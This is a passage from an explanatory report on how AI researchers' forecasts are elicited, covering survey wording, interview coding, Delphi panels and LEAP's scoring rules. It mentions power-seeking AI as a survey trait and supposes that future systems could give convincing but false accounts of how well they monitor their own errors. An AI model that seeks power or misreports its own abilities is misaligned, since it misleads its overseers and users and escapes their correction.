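Low answers are more informative, because the chance that at least one system has a trait cannot be smaller than the chance that any given system has it. The median respondent put the chance of power-seeking in at least some systems below 40%, so a consistent respondent would also put it below 40% for any given system, however similar the systems are. With 20 independent systems, the chance for each would have to be below about 2.5%. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that researchers doubted a typical system would seek power than that they expected a typical system to be surprising.

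Asking about "at least some" systems makes sense when a single one could do great harm. One power-seeking system could cause a catastrophe even if the other 19 were harmless. The wording is less useful for everyday questions. A hospital deciding whether to rely on an AI system's explanations needs to know about the system it would use.

People sometimes omit "at least some" when they report the results. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues themselves summarised the first three results in the table as forecasts about "state-of-the-art AI systems in twenty years". VentureBeat likewise reported that a large majority thought "models" would be able to do these things. Both summaries turn a forecast about one or more systems into a forecast about AI systems in general.

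### Whether users in 2028 will know a system's true reasons

The 2028 question is about "typical" state-of-the-art systems instead of "at least some". The answers were:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 26% |
| Unlikely (10–40%) | 35% |
| Even odds (40–60%) | 20% |
| Likely (60–90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (above 90%) | 5% |

These are the figures in the journal version. The AI Impacts results page lists 5% for "very unlikely", but the shares there add up to only 80%, so the 5% is almost certainly a copying error.

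About 61% of respondents thought that users would probably not be able to know the true reasons, and only 20% put the chance that they could above 50%. This forecast is clearer than any of the 2043 results because the question concerns the systems that most people would meet and defines "true reasons". It is still somewhat unclear who the users are, which matters because a company's engineers can examine a model's internal workings, while a customer sees only its output.

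The requirement that the reasons be true makes a large difference. In another part of the survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to explain a machine's moves in any computer game that machines play well, "in a way that feels concise and complete to a layman". The combined forecast was at least a 50% chance that this would be feasible within ten years. A false explanation can also satisfy a layman, so a respondent could expect convincing explanations soon and still doubt that users would know the true reasons. The question about games also differs in that it concerns what a leading laboratory could build and allows five more years.

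### Comparing the two questions about explanation

One of the 2043 traits was that at least some systems "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions". Grace and colleagues note that the median answer was "even chance", compared with "unlikely" for the 2028 question. The 2028 question asked about "typical" systems rather than "at least some", and this change in wording could produce the same difference even if researchers expected AI systems to get no better at explaining themselves over those fifteen years.

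A respondent might think that any given system, whether in 2028 or 2043, has a 4% chance of explaining itself accurately. Asked about a typical system in 2028, this person should answer "very unlikely". Asked about at least one of 20 independent systems in 2043, they should answer "even chance", because the probability is 56%. The answer rises two steps on the scale even though the respondent expects no improvement.

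The questions also set different standards. The 2028 question requires an explanation that humans can understand, while the 2043 trait mentions only accuracy and trust. An accurate account of billions of calculations might meet the 2043 standard and still be useless to a user. But a trustworthy system has to be dependably accurate, and a respondent might consider this harder than letting users learn the reasons for a single choice.

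The size of the difference is also puzzling, because the wording alone should have produced a larger difference if respondents thought of the systems as independent. Someone who gives each of 20 independent systems a 10% to 40% chance of having a trait, the range for "unlikely", should put the chance that at least one has it at 88% or more. The median for 2043 should then have been "likely" or "very likely" even without any progress, but it was only "even chance".

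Respondents may have expected the systems to be so similar that they would succeed or fail together, or they may have considered trustworthiness a much higher standard. Alternatively, many may have overlooked "at least some" and pictured a typical AI system in 2043. If so, the high figures for unexpected methods and frequent surprise would be closer to forecasts about the typical system than the wording suggests. Researchers could check this by asking the same people how likely it is that at least one system will have a trait in a given year, and what share of systems will have it that year.

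## Interviews and open-ended written answers

An interviewer could have quickly found out whether a respondent had noticed the words "at least some". People who answer in their own words can object to a question, explain how they understood it and give their reasons. But researchers then have to turn hours of talk or pages of prose into findings.

### From transcripts to counts

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer works from the same list of questions with everyone but can follow up on their answers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. The paper describes the whole procedure, from inviting participants to counting their answers.

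Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 (about 14%) agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching the academic literature and eight through workshops at machine learning conferences. The other ten came through the researchers' own contacts or on the recommendation of earlier participants, a method called snowball sampling. This method reaches people who have never published on the subject, but it can easily draw only on one circle of acquaintances. The researchers therefore asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

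Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks were. Participants heard a fixed definition when a key term first came up. The definition of such a system was deliberately broad (the system had to "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models), because a narrower one might have led participants to picture a particular kind of system. When participants made a prediction, the interviewers often asked what evidence would change their minds.

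The next step is coding, in which the researcher attaches a short label, such as "data will be the limiting factor", to every passage that expresses that idea. Some researchers choose their codes in advance, but in this study the first author read the transcripts, made codes for recurring ideas, and grouped related codes into themes. The published counts are how many transcripts contain each idea. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder for AI.

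Researchers use judgment at every step, including the last, when they decide whether a participant holds a view or has only mentioned it. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies increasingly to reserve their most capable research systems for internal use. The detailed results count only the 20 people who gave a clear answer about whether companies would release such systems. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Even if all six mixed answers counted as "internal", the total would be 16. Readers could come away with a share of 68% or 50%, depending on which result they remember. Both results may be correct, since a person can expect more secrecy than today without expecting companies to release nothing.

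A second coder can check this kind of judgment by applying the same codes to the same transcripts without seeing the first coder's decisions. The simplest comparison is the percentage of transcripts on which they agree, but two people would agree on some of them by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each find a view in 14 of 20 transcripts and make the same decision about 16 of the 20, or 80%. Two coders who each said "yes" at random 70% of the time would agree on 58% of transcripts (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the coders achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance. Even a high kappa would show only that two people can apply the codes in the same way, not that the codes capture what participants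 meant.

Field and colleagues did not measure agreement between coders, because the first author worked alone. For questions with a few possible positions, such as whether the path to automated research is clear or has major obstacles, they had Anthropic's language model Claude sort the answers. Claude received one anonymised transcript at a time, in separate sessions, so that one interview could not affect how it read the next. It could answer "unsure". Claude and the first author did different parts of the work, so neither was a second coder for the other.

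The results of an interview study depend on who is interviewed, and careful coding of the answers cannot correct for that. In this study, researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path made up of small improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. If, for example, 80% of all company researchers and 30% of all academics saw a clear path, the expected share in a sample of 15 company researchers and 5 academics would be about 68%. With 5 company researchers and 15 academics, it would be about 43%.

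Participants explained the gap in different ways. Some at the companies said they had watched progress up close and seen earlier objections fail, and some pointed out that strong believers tend to leave academia for the companies. More sceptical participants noted that companies need to impress investors. Interviews can't show which explanation is right.

### Seventeen guesses about the first human-level AI

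For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked them for a "modal guess" of what the first human-level AI would look like, meaning the single possibility they considered most likely. McLean defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than people can. Respondents were to answer from their own understanding and not defer to others.

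Seven respondents said, roughly, that the future AI system they were asked about would not differ radically from GPT-4 and the other language models of the time, which are built on a type of neural network called a transformer. They expected it to need at least some adjustments to its design and training, along with better reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and "scaffolding", the ordinary software around a model that helps it make plans and carry them out. Four leaned towards expecting something quite different.

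Two of the seven added that people should concentrate on this possibility however likely it is, because researchers can study today's language models but not a design that nobody has invented. That is a good reason to work on language models, but it isn't evidence about what will be built.

Experts had several kinds of doubts about language models. Adam Gleave, who heads the research nonprofit FAR AI, pointed out that developers cannot enlarge these models indefinitely because they will run out of training data. There may be enough data to reach human level first, but if there isn't, developers will need a system that learns more from less. Gleave's argument depends on how much data is needed to reach human level, which nobody knew, and it leaves open what kind of system would replace language models. A more efficient learner might still be a neural network trained mostly on text, which some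 people would call a modified language model.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, suggested that a truly general system may need to reason in something other than words. People think in images, intuitions and feelings as well as sentences, but a language model working through a problem step by step mostly has to write the steps out as text. Greenblatt thought that models would probably need a deeper recurrent design, which feeds a model's internal results back into it, to store and manipulate ideas that have no wording. Here too, the result could be called either a new kind of system or an improved transformer.

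Developers train language models on short tasks, such as solving a textbook mathematics problem. Gleave regarded it as a key uncertainty whether skill at these can grow into skill at long tasks, such as writing the textbook. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, reasoned that if AI is best at short tasks and gets steadily worse as they lengthen, a system that can work alone for a month will already be extraordinarily good at anything shorter. Ngo expected such a system's predecessors to have published a number of theoretical physics papers. Greenblatt gave about a 40% chance that the first systems to automate most human labour would seem much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others.

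Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, noted that not long before, many people had expected the first general system to resemble AlphaGo, because AlphaGo was the exciting breakthrough of its day. He guessed that AGI would differ from language models about as much as language models differ from AlphaGo. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR AI argued that deep learning had produced all the breakthroughs since 2010 and would probably continue to do so. AlphaGo and language models are both products of deep learning, so Filan and Garriga-Alonso can both be right. Together, their arguments suggest that today's favourite design may not last, but that its successor will probably come from the same broad family. Three of the four people who discussed the matter thought the first human-level AI would most likely consist of neural networks of some kind.

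Filan also imagined Google with human-level language models, which would give it something like an unlimited supply of new graduates. Filan argued that Google still could not hand itself over to them, because it would soon run out of supervisors and because language models can't build phones or maintain servers. This is less convincing as an objection to McLean's question, because supervision is a cognitive task that a system meeting the definition could do, and the definition leaves out physical work.

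David Krueger, a machine learning researcher and later one of Field's co-authors, imagined many different networks that communicate and sometimes act as one. Such designs often fail now because they need too much adjustment by hand, but Krueger thought earlier AI systems could make the adjustments. Krueger gave a 60–80% chance that human-level AI would rely primarily on deep learning, but said deep learning "might not be even close to the whole story".

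Of the 17 respondents, seven expected something like a language model, four did not, and six are in neither group. McLean warns that "N respondents held view X" means that at least N people held the view and thought it worth raising, not that the others disagreed, because not every topic came up in every interview. The share who expected something like a language model would be 41% if none of the six did and 76% if all six did. Among the 11 whose views McLean classified, it is 64%.

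McLean also sorted the answers informally. One chart shows how many breakthroughs as large as the transformer respondents thought were needed before human-level AI. McLean asked some respondents directly and inferred the others' answers from the "vibe" of the conversation. McLean labels the chart with a joke about its scientific rigour and calls the whole project a qualitative interpretation that readers should take lightly.

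### When respondents answer a different question

Many of McLean's respondents called the definition of human-level AI a bad one, or said another question was more interesting, and then answered a different question. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind objected that no human can do anywhere near 100% of cognitive tasks, so the definition set the bar much too high to be called "human-level". Krueger worried that the bar would move, because AI will change which tasks are economically valuable. Greenblatt preferred to discuss the first AI useful enough to greatly change the safety situation, for example by making AI research 15 or 20 times faster.

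These substitutions matter because they change which system is "first". An AI that speeds up research twentyfold might still fail at many ordinary jobs, and it could arrive years before one that can do everything. If so, it would probably look more like today's models because less time would have passed. Turner thought that the first dangerous system, the first to act strongly as an agent, would come some time after the first human-level one. Two people who expect the same sequence of systems can therefore give different answers if one describes the research accelerator and the other describes the dangerous agent.

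McLean treats answers as referring to roughly the original definition and mentions cases where a respondent meant something substantially different. The wording of the questions changed over the year as participants gave feedback, which probably improved them but made early and late answers harder to compare. In a questionnaire, people with the same objections would have ticked a box for whichever system they had in mind, and nobody would have known which system they meant.

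The choice of participants is the other main weakness. McLean looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, and also considered seniority and ease of access. All the participants accepted, at least to some degree, that AI could threaten human existence. McLean approached some of MIRI's staff, but nobody from MIRI took part, so several respondents' criticisms of MIRI went unanswered. Gleave and Garriga-Alonso worked for FAR AI, which funded the project.

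One reader of *Big Picture AI Safety* complained that most of the 17 participants worked for leading AI companies, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, or for groups close to them. Another replied that "representative" has no single meaning. It could mean giving everyone who has worked on AI safety an equal chance of selection, or giving more weight to influential people or to people whose judgment one respects. It isn't obvious which way a different selection would have moved the count on language models, but replacing three or four participants could have reversed it.

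### Interviewing people who already expect scaling to work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, chose its experts partly by their opinion on the main dispute about construction. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, combined interviews inside and outside the institute with a literature review and a staff workshop. They wanted to know what still prevented AI from automating most cognitive labour, as of September 2025. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), a summary published that October, puts the number of limitations at eight and describes them under six headings, each with signs that would show progress:

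| Limitation | Possible signs of progress |
|---|---|
| Tasks whose results are hard to verify | Wins in competitions that need human judges, such as essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer tasks completed, in software and elsewhere; deliberate efforts to stay on task in a model's written reasoning |
| Complex, messy environments | Success in field tests, such as running a small business |
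| Reliability | Better scores on tests of long chains of reasoning and of invented facts |
| Adaptability | Better use of background information; models that update themselves from experience outside the laboratory |
| Original insight | More AI-generated hypotheses that prove correct; AI-written papers in leading journals |

The number of limitations depends partly on how researchers code the answers. In their abstract, Heitmann and colleagues group the limitations into four broad kinds and count eight indicators of progress. A coder could count hard-to-verify tasks and long tasks as two limitations or as two examples of one, depending on how they think the two are related.

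AISI explains several of the limitations. Developers can improve a model quickly at mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers and reward the correct ones. The results of a strategic decision may take years to appear, and even then their cause may be unclear, so good decisions are hard to identify and reward. Unreliability matters most on long tasks because errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

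The signs of progress can also be checked later. The evaluator METR had found that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, and AISI noted that if this trend continued, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2030. However, a model can show a sign of progress without fully overcoming the limitation. It might win an essay prize and still give poor strategic advice. One of Field and colleagues' participants described a similar problem with "red lines", thresholds meant to trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Making a threshold more concrete also makes it track the danger people are worried about less closely.

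AISI mostly interviewed experts who think that continued scaling of language models will be enough to produce AGI, because it wanted to examine barriers in the relatively near future. It acknowledges this and warns that its report does not represent the full range of expert opinion. In the AAAI survey, a minority of respondents thought scaling would be enough.

The interviews can't be evidence about whether scaling will be enough. If nearly every interviewee believes it will, that result reflects who the organisers chose to interview.

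Choosing experts who are optimistic about scaling also tends to produce a list of limitations that look surmountable. A study like AISI's would probably not include an expert who thinks that language models will never form a reliable picture of the physical world and that AGI therefore needs a new design, so the obstacle this expert considers most serious might never be mentioned. An expert who sees the same weakness but expects scaling to fix it would be included, and might list it as one problem among several or leave it out as nearly solved. The literature review could have restored some obstacles that the interviews missed.

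AISI could have asked sceptics to assume that scaling will succeed and to say what developers would have to overcome first. That would have kept the focus on the near term without excluding anyone. But the sceptics would have had to reason carefully about a world they consider unlikely, which Carlsmith warns people do badly. Believers in scaling can easily imagine that world and have probably thought about it for longer, which is a good reason to ask them.

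Selecting interviewees by viewpoint makes some findings stronger. Most of the experts AISI interviewed agreed that models' failure to produce original scientific insights was a major shortcoming, and some thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release. These criticisms are more persuasive from people who expect scaling to work than from sceptics, because people who expect scaling to work have no motive to exaggerate the problems. The belief that "scaling will be enough" is also less strict than it sounds if some of the people who hold it expect developers to add a new way of learning.

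AISI attributes these opinions to "most" or "some" experts. The list of limitations also draws on published research and a workshop of AISI's own staff, so a limitation's place on the list doesn't show how many interviewees raised it.

### Essays about life with AI

Elon University has asked for written predictions about digital technology for more than twenty years, working with Pew Research Center until 2023. Its canvasses reach a much broader group than the interviews do, including sociologists, librarians, consultants and former officials as well as computer scientists. *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) reports on the round held in October and November 2023. Of the 328 people who took part, 251 answered multiple-choice questions and 166 wrote an answer to the main open-ended question, which asked how life would have changed by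 2040 and what people were most likely to gain and lose.

Two people read the answers without help from AI and found five themes: people will have to rethink what it means to be human, institutions need rebuilding, AI could weaken people's abilities, human misuse is a bigger worry than AI "going rogue", and there will be large benefits. All five are mainly about people and institutions, which is unsurprising given the question. Respondents had also just rated AI's likely effect on 25 areas of life, including privacy, employment and elections, which may have encouraged them to write about those areas. Everyone saw the closed questions first, so there is no comparison group to measure how much the order influenced the answers.

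The same round included three closed questions about AGI, which 231 people answered. They split almost evenly on whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, with 45% calling this likely and 49% unlikely. This occurrence question also requires scientific agreement, so someone who is sure that AGI will exist by 2040 could still think a consensus unlikely. Nearly half (48%) thought it likely that AGI could pose an existential risk at some point.

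The Imagining the Digital Future Center, which runs the canvasses, did not ask for written answers about AGI, so it missed a good opportunity to learn what 231 people had in mind. Some may have pictured a very good assistant that does what people ask, and others a system with its own goals. These two groups could reasonably disagree about the risk of AGI even if they agreed about how risky each system would be.

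Written answers to broad questions can still contain forecasts about the character of AI, but a reader has to separate them from forecasts about society. A useful test is whether an investigator could check the claim by examining the system alone, or would have to watch what people do. Four predictions that Anderson and Rainie collected for the 2026 round, which asked about human resilience, can be divided like this:

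| Respondent | What the AI will be like | What people will do |
|---|---|---|
| John Smart | AIs will claim to be conscious | Society will grant them rights |
| Gary Bolles | Agents will build models of how individuals think and write programs on request | The need for traditional websites will fade |
| Paul Saffo | AI will be beguiling to interact with | People will choose never to be alone, and lose solitude |
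| Nigel Cameron | AI will be able to do many existing jobs (implied) | Institutions will keep lowering the retirement age to keep employment high |

The two parts of Smart's prediction could come true separately. AIs might claim to be conscious and receive no rights, or receive some legal status without claiming to be conscious. The first part is about what AIs will say, not whether they are conscious, so transcripts could be enough to check it. Saffo's trait, being beguiling, is harder to classify because it depends partly on the system and partly on its users.

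Many of the essays assume that AI systems will have some trait and argue about its consequences. Anderson and Rainie summarise a widespread worry that complex, opaque AI systems will increasingly guide decisions about jobs, loans and medical care, often beyond human understanding or oversight. Grace and colleagues asked for a forecast of a similar trait in their question about true reasons, but these essays take opacity as a premise. They are poor evidence that AI systems will be opaque, since few respondents were asked to defend that premise and many have no special knowledge of how AI systems work. They are better evidence about the consequences of opacity, because a sociologist may well be a better judge than a machine learning engineer of how people will treat an adviser they can't understand.

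In the 2026 round, some people said they had used language models to help with their written answers, a problem that interviews mostly avoid. Anderson and Rainie asked the 251 essay writers about this, and 197 answered. Of these, 74% said they had used no models, 19% that they had used one or more "somewhat", and 7% that the models had made a significant difference. About 50 people therefore reported some help, but nobody checked the replies.

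Respondents can use a language model to correct their grammar without harming the evidence, but it becomes a problem when the model supplies ideas. A theme that appears in thirty essays seems important because thirty people apparently thought of it separately, but if ten of them consulted similar models, those ten may have gotten it from a common source. Anderson and Rainie could test for this by comparing how often each theme appears in essays written with and without a model's help. They also used language models to help identify the broad themes, which they had not done in 2023, so a difference between the themes of the two rounds could come from the respondents, the question or the method of sorting.

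### What open and closed answers can each provide

Open answers are best at revealing possibilities and reasons. None of the lists in the questionnaires from 2009 to 2025 had an option for reasoning that takes place outside language, so an expert with Greenblatt's view could have filled in all four without expressing it. Gleave and Filan both leaned towards expecting future AI to differ from today's language models, but for different reasons. A method that needs far less training data would address Gleave's worry but not Filan's. Twenty-two of Field and colleagues' transcripts include milestones or evidence that would change the participant's mind, information that a ticked box for "unlikely" doesn't provide.

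Closed answers are much better for measuring how common a view is. Everyone considers the same statement, so silence on a topic is not mistaken for disagreement, and researchers don't have to interpret what respondents meant. Grace and colleagues have about 650 answers on each of their eleven traits, including from people who would never have raised power-seeking themselves. Interviews take too long for samples of that size. Even if McLean's 17 experts had been a random sample and all had answered clearly, a result of 7 out of 17 would be compatible with a true share of about 20% to 65%. A view held by one expert in ten would have about a 17% chance of not appearing in such a sample.

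Researchers can combine the strengths of interviews and closed questions by holding the interviews first and basing the questions on what they hear. Respondents could then estimate how likely the first human-level AI is to reason outside language or to consist of many networks that communicate, and could choose among the definitions that McLean's participants preferred. The options would still come from the interviewees. If all of them expected scaling to work, the possibilities they overlooked could also be missing from the answers of thousands of respondents.

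## Panels that turn free answers into scored forecasts

Asking experts an open question and then building closed questions from their answers is an old technique. It is often the first step of the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and others at RAND developed in the 1950s to get a joint judgment from experts without bringing them into one room. At a meeting, a senior or talkative person can sway everyone else, and people dislike changing their minds in public. Delphi replaces the meeting with a series of questionnaires:

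1. Each expert answers alone, often in free text, and nobody on the panel learns who gave which answer.
2. The organisers summarise the answers. Free text becomes a list of options, and numbers become a median and an interquartile range.
3. The experts see the summary, usually with some of the reasons behind it, and answer again. Anyone far from the median may have to explain why.
4. The organisers repeat this until the answers stop changing or they have held the planned number of rounds.

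In an early experiment, published by Dalkey and Helmer in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to reduce American munitions output by a given amount. Their estimates were far apart at first and moved much closer together over the rounds. This convergence is hard to interpret, since some experts may have read a good argument while others may have moved towards the median because it seemed safe. Anonymity protects experts from a domineering colleague, but they can still see what the majority thinks.

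Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues used Delphi in 2020 for *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*. Their experts judged which questions and methods researchers should work on first, so the study produced research priorities rather than a description of future AI systems. One of the highest priorities was how to validate forecasts before events have fully settled them. Delphi provides no way to do this because it ends when the experts stop revising their answers.

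### How LEAP works

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) turns its experts' free answers into forecasting questions and pays for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute has run it since June 2025 and plans roughly monthly surveys for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, or waves. A total of 339 experts completed at least one: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

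The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would likely consult, such as highly cited researchers, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at think tanks. They receive about $167 for each survey and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued written reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each wave of five or six questions, nearly three times as long as Grace and colleagues' questionnaire took.

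The people who joined differed from the people the institute invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it includes many people who worry about AI. The institute counted anyone who works on AI safety as having ties to it. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the answers of under-represented groups, and their main results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for differences within a group, for example if the laboratory staff who had time for a monthly survey think differently from their colleagues.

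Unlike Delphi panelists, LEAP panelists forecast without first seeing a summary of the group's answers. They can compare their forecasts with everyone else's after the institute publishes the results. The institute intends to repeat some questions each year, so the panel may come to resemble a very slow Delphi.

### Seven limitations of AI systems in 2030

In the first wave, the institute asked panelists to write down the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in 2025, and those that experts would name by 2030. It defined a cognitive limitation as a deficiency in a system's capabilities that constrains its economic value or real-world impact. The team then listed the most common responses, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the project's launch post.

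The list of seven became a question in the second wave, most of which was about AI in science. The institute asked what percentage of its expert panelists would agree, by the end of 2030, that each item was a serious limitation of state-of-the-art systems. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts took part. The medians and interquartile ranges in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were:

| Limitation | What panelists were to imagine | Median forecast | Interquartile range |
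|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and continual learning | Systems can't reliably notice their own errors, know when to ask for help or go on learning after training | 55% | 30–70% |
| Embodiment and robotics | They do badly in the physical world and with inputs other than text and images | 50% | 30–75% |
| Generalisation | They do badly at tasks they were not trained on | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | They give plausible but false information | 35% | 20–60% |
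| Reasoning | Their reasoning is shallow outside mathematics and coding | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between systems | They can't coordinate effectively with other AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | They can't keep and use information across sessions or long interactions | 20% | 10–40% |

The 55% is the median expert's forecast of the share of experts who will hold the view in 2030, not the share who hold it now or the probability that the limitation will exist. The forecasts varied widely. For embodiment, the lowest tenth of the experts expected fewer than 20% of the panel to agree, while the highest tenth expected more than 90%. Members of the public distinguished much less between the seven, with medians of 25% to 35%.

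Many of these forecasts reflected the familiar disagreement about scaling. Panelists who expected few votes for a limitation tended to think that more computing power, larger models and more data would improve reasoning, memory and embodiment. Those who expected many votes often argued that the limitations are connected and that developers will need new architectures to overcome them.

Most panelists thought developers could solve the memory problem and disagreed mainly about when and how completely. Optimists pointed to databases that a model can search and to systems that record earlier work. Pessimists answered that models use their context less well as it grows, and that no system could work continuously for years as a human expert does. On hallucination, some expected document retrieval, tools and automatic checks to reduce errors so much that only a minority would still call them serious.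 Others thought errors would remain a problem in medicine and law, where a single mistake can do great harm.

Those who expected reasoning to improve cited the previous year's rapid progress and the gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. Sceptics thought this would work for mathematics and code, which have clear rules, but not for informal reasoning about a messy world. Optimists about generalisation expected help from synthetic training data and from models that learn while they work on a problem, whereas pessimists thought the weakness was inherent in the architecture. Many panelists thought collaboration between AI systems mainly required shared technical standards, which companies have strong commercial reasons to agree on, although some noted that companies' competing interests also get in the way.

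In the debate about embodiment, one panelist called Waymo's driverless car a robot on wheels and took it as proof that machines can manage in physical space. But a car that stays on roads needs few of the skills that a robot needs on a building site. A roboticist on the panel argued that embodied AI is severely short of data, because developers have to put robots to work in real places to collect it.

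Hardly anyone defended a low forecast for metacognition. Panelists complained that models "don't know what they don't know", and one wrote that they did not know how reinforcement learning could fix this. The order of the medians roughly follows whether panelists could name an existing remedy. They could name several for memory but almost none for metacognition. The ranking is therefore good evidence of which problems had promising solutions in 2025, but weaker evidence about 2030, because a single new training method could move metacognition from the top of the list to the bottom.

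### How the list was made

When the institute asked its open questions, it gave panelists three examples of cognitive limitations: hallucination, short task horizons and limited metacognition. Hallucination and metacognition both made the list. They would probably have appeared anyway, but some panelists may have mentioned them because they had just read the examples.

The prizes also rewarded rare answers that could then be left out of the next question. The institute told panelists that they were likely to win $200 if they proposed an important limitation that others rarely mentioned but would accept on reflection. It then built the list for the next question from the most common answers. The UK AI Security Institute's list of limitations from the same period includes tasks whose results are hard to verify, but LEAP's list has no separate item for them.

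Two of the items combine things that could turn out differently. By 2030 a system might learn continuously from experience and still be a poor judge of its own mistakes. A panelist who notices this still has to agree or disagree with the combined item. Metacognition may have the highest median partly because either problem would be enough for it to remain a limitation.

A limitation counts as "serious" if it continues to constrain the economic value or real-world impact of the best systems. This depends on what people want to use them for, so the 35% for hallucination is compatible with almost any error rate. If hospitals hope to let AI prescribe drugs in 2030, one invented fact in 10,000 answers could hold back more value than one in ten did when people mostly used chatbots to draft emails.

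### Letting the panel decide

In January 2031 the institute will ask the panel whether each limitation remains serious, and panelists will choose "agree" or "disagree". The percentage who agree will be the correct answer to the forecasting question. Murphy and colleagues prefer to settle questions with outside data, but no official statistic measures how serious AI's limitations are, so they use the panel's answers to reward accurate forecasts.

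However, panelists forecast expert opinion, which can be wrong. If the best systems of 2031 give convincing but false accounts of how well they monitor their own errors, most of the panel might vote that metacognition is no longer a limitation. The prize would then go to the people who predicted the panel's mistake instead of those who predicted the real weakness. The risk is smaller for long-term memory, because a panelist can tell a system something and check a month later whether it remembers. Panel resolution is least reliable for traits that a system can appear to have without having them, such as giving the true reasons for its choices.

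Panelists also have to predict the opinions of some voters who have not joined the panel yet. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second. If the panel changes a great deal by 2031, the institute will reweight the votes or recruit a new panel with a similar mix of professions.

### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

Another question from the first wave used the same procedure. The institute described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each as the best match for the progress that had occurred. The descriptions include:

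| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Good enough for mainstream publishers after normal editing | Good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Research | AI reviews literature and cleans data; breakthroughs come from people | Automated laboratories with human assistants improve existing technology | AI does years of work in days, weeks or months |
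| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers slowly in some modern homes | Do so in any American home as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

The average expert's forecast was 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves about 49% for moderate. In their original paper, Murphy and colleagues reported the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. But a forecast share of votes is not a probability, as two imaginary panelists show:

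| | Panelist A | Panelist B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the vote | Certain that 30% will choose "rapid" | 30% chance that everyone will choose "rapid", 70% chance that nobody will |
| Average share expected | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of a majority for "rapid" | 0% | 30% |

The scoring rule leads both of them to answer 30. LEAP scores single-number forecasts by squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result. If X is the eventual share of votes and r is the panelist's answer, then:

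expected squared error = variance of X + (mean of X − r)²

The panelist can't change the variance, so the best answer is the mean. If B answers 30, the expected error is 0.3 × 70² + 0.7 × 30², or 2,100. Answering 0 would raise it to 3,000, and answering 100 to 7,000. B therefore does best by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong by at least 30 points. Because A and B both answer 30, their answers don't show that A rules out a majority for "rapid" and B does not.

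A prize for only the most accurate panelists would give B a reason to answer 0, which has a 70% chance of being exactly right. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can encourage people to give more extreme forecasts than they believe.

The average share does correspond to one probability. It is the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". To get from there to a forecaster's own probability of rapid progress, one has to know how reliable the forecaster thinks the voters will be:

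expected share = P(rapid) × (share who vote "rapid" if it is) + P(not rapid) × (share who vote "rapid" if it isn't)

The same forecast of 23% is compatible with very different beliefs:

| Expected votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected votes for "rapid" if it isn't | Forecaster's own probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
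| 80% | 20% | 5% |

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected to reporting the shares as probabilities. Bouchard compared them to a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, which doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. A LEAP author replied in the comments that the results could still be expressed as the probability that a scenario would best match reality. The author cited research on using a crowd's judgment in place of an outside event, and added that the format lets the institute reward accuracy.

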